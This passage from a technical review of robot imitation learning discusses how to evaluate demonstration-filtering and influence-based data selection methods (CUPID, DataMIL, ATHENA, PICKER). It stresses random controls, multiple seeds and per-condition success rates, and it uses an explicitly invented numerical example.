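The last two comparisons usually need a simulator, where one can establish feasibility by construction or by training a separate policy on each demonstration for a long time. Training on only the feasible demonstrations does not set a strict upper limit on performance, because nearly feasible ones may help too.

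If the method uses soft weights, the random control should shuffle them among the demonstrations. This keeps the same set of weights but removes their connection to feasibility. Demonstrations also differ in length, so the control should match the number of steps as well as the number of demonstrations.

All the policies should train for the same number of steps, but this can favour smaller datasets, because the policy sees each demonstration more often. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, checked this by training their all-data baseline for longer. Its success rate was 43.4% with the normal number of steps, 44.1% with twice as many and 38.4% with four times as many, so its poor results were not due to too little training.

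### How a random control changes the conclusion

In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 demonstrations, 100 from the learner's own body and 900 from other robots. The learner can actually reproduce 300 of the 900. A filter drops 600 of the 900, and the laboratory trains five policies on each set.

| Training set | Demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 41% |
| After the filter | 400 | 58% |
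| 600 of the 900 dropped at random | 400 | 57% |
| Learner's own only | 100 | 50% |
| Truly feasible | 400 | 72% |

Removing demonstrations by score added 17 points, but removing them at random added 16, as the third row shows. Dropping any 600 demonstrations from the other robots raises the share of the learner's own demonstrations from 10% to 25%, which explains nearly all of the improvement. The score contributed at most one point, well within the variation between training runs. Without the third row, the laboratory would have credited the score with all 17 points. The last row shows that a better score could have added another 14 points.

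The control has to drop demonstrations from the same group as the filter does. If the laboratory had dropped 600 at random from all 1,000, the learner's own demonstrations would still have made up 10% of the data, and success might have been 39%. The filter would then seem to have raised success by 19 points, even though the laboratory could have gained nearly all of them by using a label that named the robot in each recording.

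A random control can also make a method look better. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 720 demonstrations of six tasks for a real two-armed robot, then selected two-thirds of them in different ways. Each policy made 25 attempts per task.

| Training set | Success |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Random two-thirds | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds with the best quality labels | 47.3% |
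| Two-thirds chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |

An ordinary significance test on the 150 attempts gives a p-value of about 0.15 for ATHENA compared with using all the data, and about 0.002 compared with random selection. Using less data lowered performance by ten points, but good selection more than made up for the drop. The test treats the attempts as independent and does not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

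Dass and colleagues' results for a Tiago robot show why it helps to include a control trained only on the learner's own demonstrations. With only the robot's own 20 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 33% of attempts at a sink task. Adding randomly chosen data from other robots raised this to 44%, and adding data chosen by their method instead raised it to 64%. About a third of the total gain came from adding more data, regardless of how it was chosen. They trained only one policy on each dataset.

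### Checks that are often missing

Each seed should repeat the whole procedure, including training the score and randomly choosing which demonstrations to drop. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points requires about 17 runs per method. A 20-point difference requires about six. The point-mass test of EF-GAIfO showed that more attempts with the same policy don't replace more training runs. Each policy still needs enough attempts, because a 60% success rate over 25 attempts has a margin of error of about 19 points.

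**Proportions of infeasible data.** A method tested on one mix of feasible and infeasible data may work only on that mix, particularly if the designers chose the mix so that unweighted training would fail, as Cao and colleagues did. Testing several proportions of infeasible data, such as 0%, 25%, 50% and 90%, is more informative.

The advantage of a selection method often depends on how much data it keeps. Dass and colleagues' method clearly beat two similarity-based methods when each kept 5% or 10% of the data, but all three did about equally well at 20% or more. Jeong and colleagues' method, PICKER, beat random selection by 4.8 percentage points when it chose 50 demonstrations per task, but by only 0.5 points when it chose 450. Random selection's success rates at the four sizes they tried were 33.0%, 30.3%, 35.0% and 33.1%. These irregular changes are probably noise of a few points, so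 the 4.8-point lead is uncertain too. Researchers who pick the best threshold should measure its final result on starting positions they didn't use to pick it.

Suppose 10% of the attempts start with a cup at the far edge of the table. If filtering raises success from 70% to 76% on the other attempts but lowers it from 60% to 10% on these, the average still rises from 69.0% to 69.4%. Only separate success rates for each group of starting states would reveal the loss.

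One test is to apply the score to data where every demonstration is feasible. A good score should keep nearly all of them, and the policy should do as well as one trained on everything. A filter that always removes the lowest-scoring 30% will fail this test. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on a simulated assembly task called Square, even though the demonstrators varied in skill. On an easier lifting task, the policy succeeded every time when trained on all the data, so filtering could not improve it.

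### Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the policy

A different way to select demonstrations is to estimate how each one changes the trained policy. The direct method is to remove a demonstration, retrain, and compare the results, but this would require a training run for every demonstration. The effect of a single demonstration would also usually be smaller than the variation between runs. As *TUCO* (2026) explains in applying the idea to simulated demonstrations, influence functions instead estimate the effect of a small change in one example's weight:

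influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

ℓ is the example's training loss and f is the measure of performance. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the example pushes the policy's parameters, H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the trained parameters, and ∇f describes how that change affects performance. A positive influence means giving the example more weight should improve performance.

For a robot, f should be the success rate, but this depends on the physics of the task, which the policy's designers usually cannot differentiate. CUPID avoids differentiating the physics by running the trained policy and counting each success as 1 and each failure as −1. It then estimates how much each demonstration raised the probability of each action in those runs. If a demonstration contributed 0.3 to the actions in one successful run and 0.1 and 0.5 to those in two failed runs, its average influence is (0.3 − 0.1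 − 0.5)/3 = −0.1, so removing it should help. The rankings of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on the most difficult one.

Dass and colleagues use a second approach, datamodels, which predict a policy's performance by adding up one number for each demonstration or segment in its training set. On small problems, they find these numbers by training 10,000 policies, each on a random tenth of the data, and fitting a linear regression to the results. For larger policies, they differentiate through the last part of training instead. They measure performance by the error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task, which avoids running the robot. In a simulated test, using this error instead of actual success rates lowered the final success rate only slightly.

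QoQ and PICKER use simpler comparisons. QoQ scores a step by how closely its gradient matches that of the most similar step in a small set of good demonstrations. PICKER compares a pretrained policy's errors in different situations. If the policy represents two situations similarly and errs in the same direction in both, training on one should correct the error in the other.

| Method | What it needs besides the dataset | Cost |
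|---|---|---|
| CUPID (Agia and colleagues) | A trained policy and 25–100 runs | About as much computing as training the policy |
| DataMIL by regression (Dass and colleagues) | Target demonstrations | 60–70 GPU-hours, shared by 50 tasks |
| DataMIL by differentiation (Dass and colleagues) | Target demonstrations | 3–5 times normal training |
| ATHENA (Xu and colleagues) | A trained policy and runs | 25.7 GPU-hours, down from 8,054.6 without its shortcuts |
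| QoQ (Lee and colleagues) | A trained policy and good demonstrations | 13.1 minutes per task, measured by Jeong and colleagues |
| PICKER (Jeong and colleagues) | A pretrained policy and target demonstrations | 2.1 minutes per task |

### Hand-made quality measures

Agia and colleagues removed the simulated demonstrations with the lowest quality labels first. The average label rose as expected, but policy success fell on two of three tasks.

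In one real task, a robot had to move a box under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slid the box, and 40 picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the box and failed every time, while the policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Policies trained using two quality measures also kept sliding the box, because those measures favoured smooth, consistent motion and so did not favour the pick-and-place demonstrations.

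CUPID did better when combined with a quality measure on a knot-tying task and on simulated data from people of mixed skill. In ATHENA's comparison, however, the set with the best quality labels did slightly worse than a random set. All 720 demonstrations in that comparison were already good, so there may have been little difference in quality among them.

### Influence methods need random controls too

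Jeong and colleagues compared several of these methods with random selection on ten simulated tasks. A random subset gave 30.9% success, QoQ 29.8%, DataMIL 30.8% and PICKER 35.3%. Training on only the five demonstrations of each target task gave 31.8%.

This contrasts with Dass and colleagues' real-robot results, where DataMIL averaged 61.0% and random selection 30.9%. The setups differ in ways that could matter, since Jeong and colleagues trained one policy on a single set chosen for all ten tasks, whereas Dass and colleagues usually selected data for a single task. Each group also reported that its own method performed best. Until someone else repeats the comparison, a random control is reasonable for influence methods as well as for feasibility scores.

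These methods also apply to fewer settings than feasibility scores. They were built for behaviour cloning, so they do not apply directly to adversarial imitation. With state-only demonstrations, errors in the actions inferred by the inverse model also affect the influence estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that the good demonstrations and the training data come from the same kind of robot, and leave data from different robots to future work.

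### When influence and feasibility disagree

A low feasibility score and a negative influence both support removing a demonstration, but the two estimates are not fully independent if they rely on the same inverse model.

A demonstration that is scored as feasible but has a negative influence may be poor, or it may teach a fragile strategy, like sliding the box. It could also be infeasible in a way the score doesn't measure, such as requiring more force than the learner has. Replaying it on the learner would help tell these apart.

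A demonstration scored as infeasible but with a positive influence may contain a useful approach to an object before the part the learner can't perform, or the score may be wrong because the motion is difficult. Such demonstrations are good candidates for trimming or for scoring again with a better controller. The data that helped the Tiago robot came entirely from other robots, but nobody measured how much of it the Tiago could reproduce.

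An influence near zero is weak evidence about feasibility. If 50 demonstrations show the same easy motion, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Removing one infeasible demonstration from 1,000 similar ones also changes almost nothing, although removing all 1,000 could change the policy a great deal. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that adding up individual influences ignores such interactions. The most reliable way to settle a disagreement is to train with and without the whole disputed group, using several seeds and removing a random group of the same size as a control.
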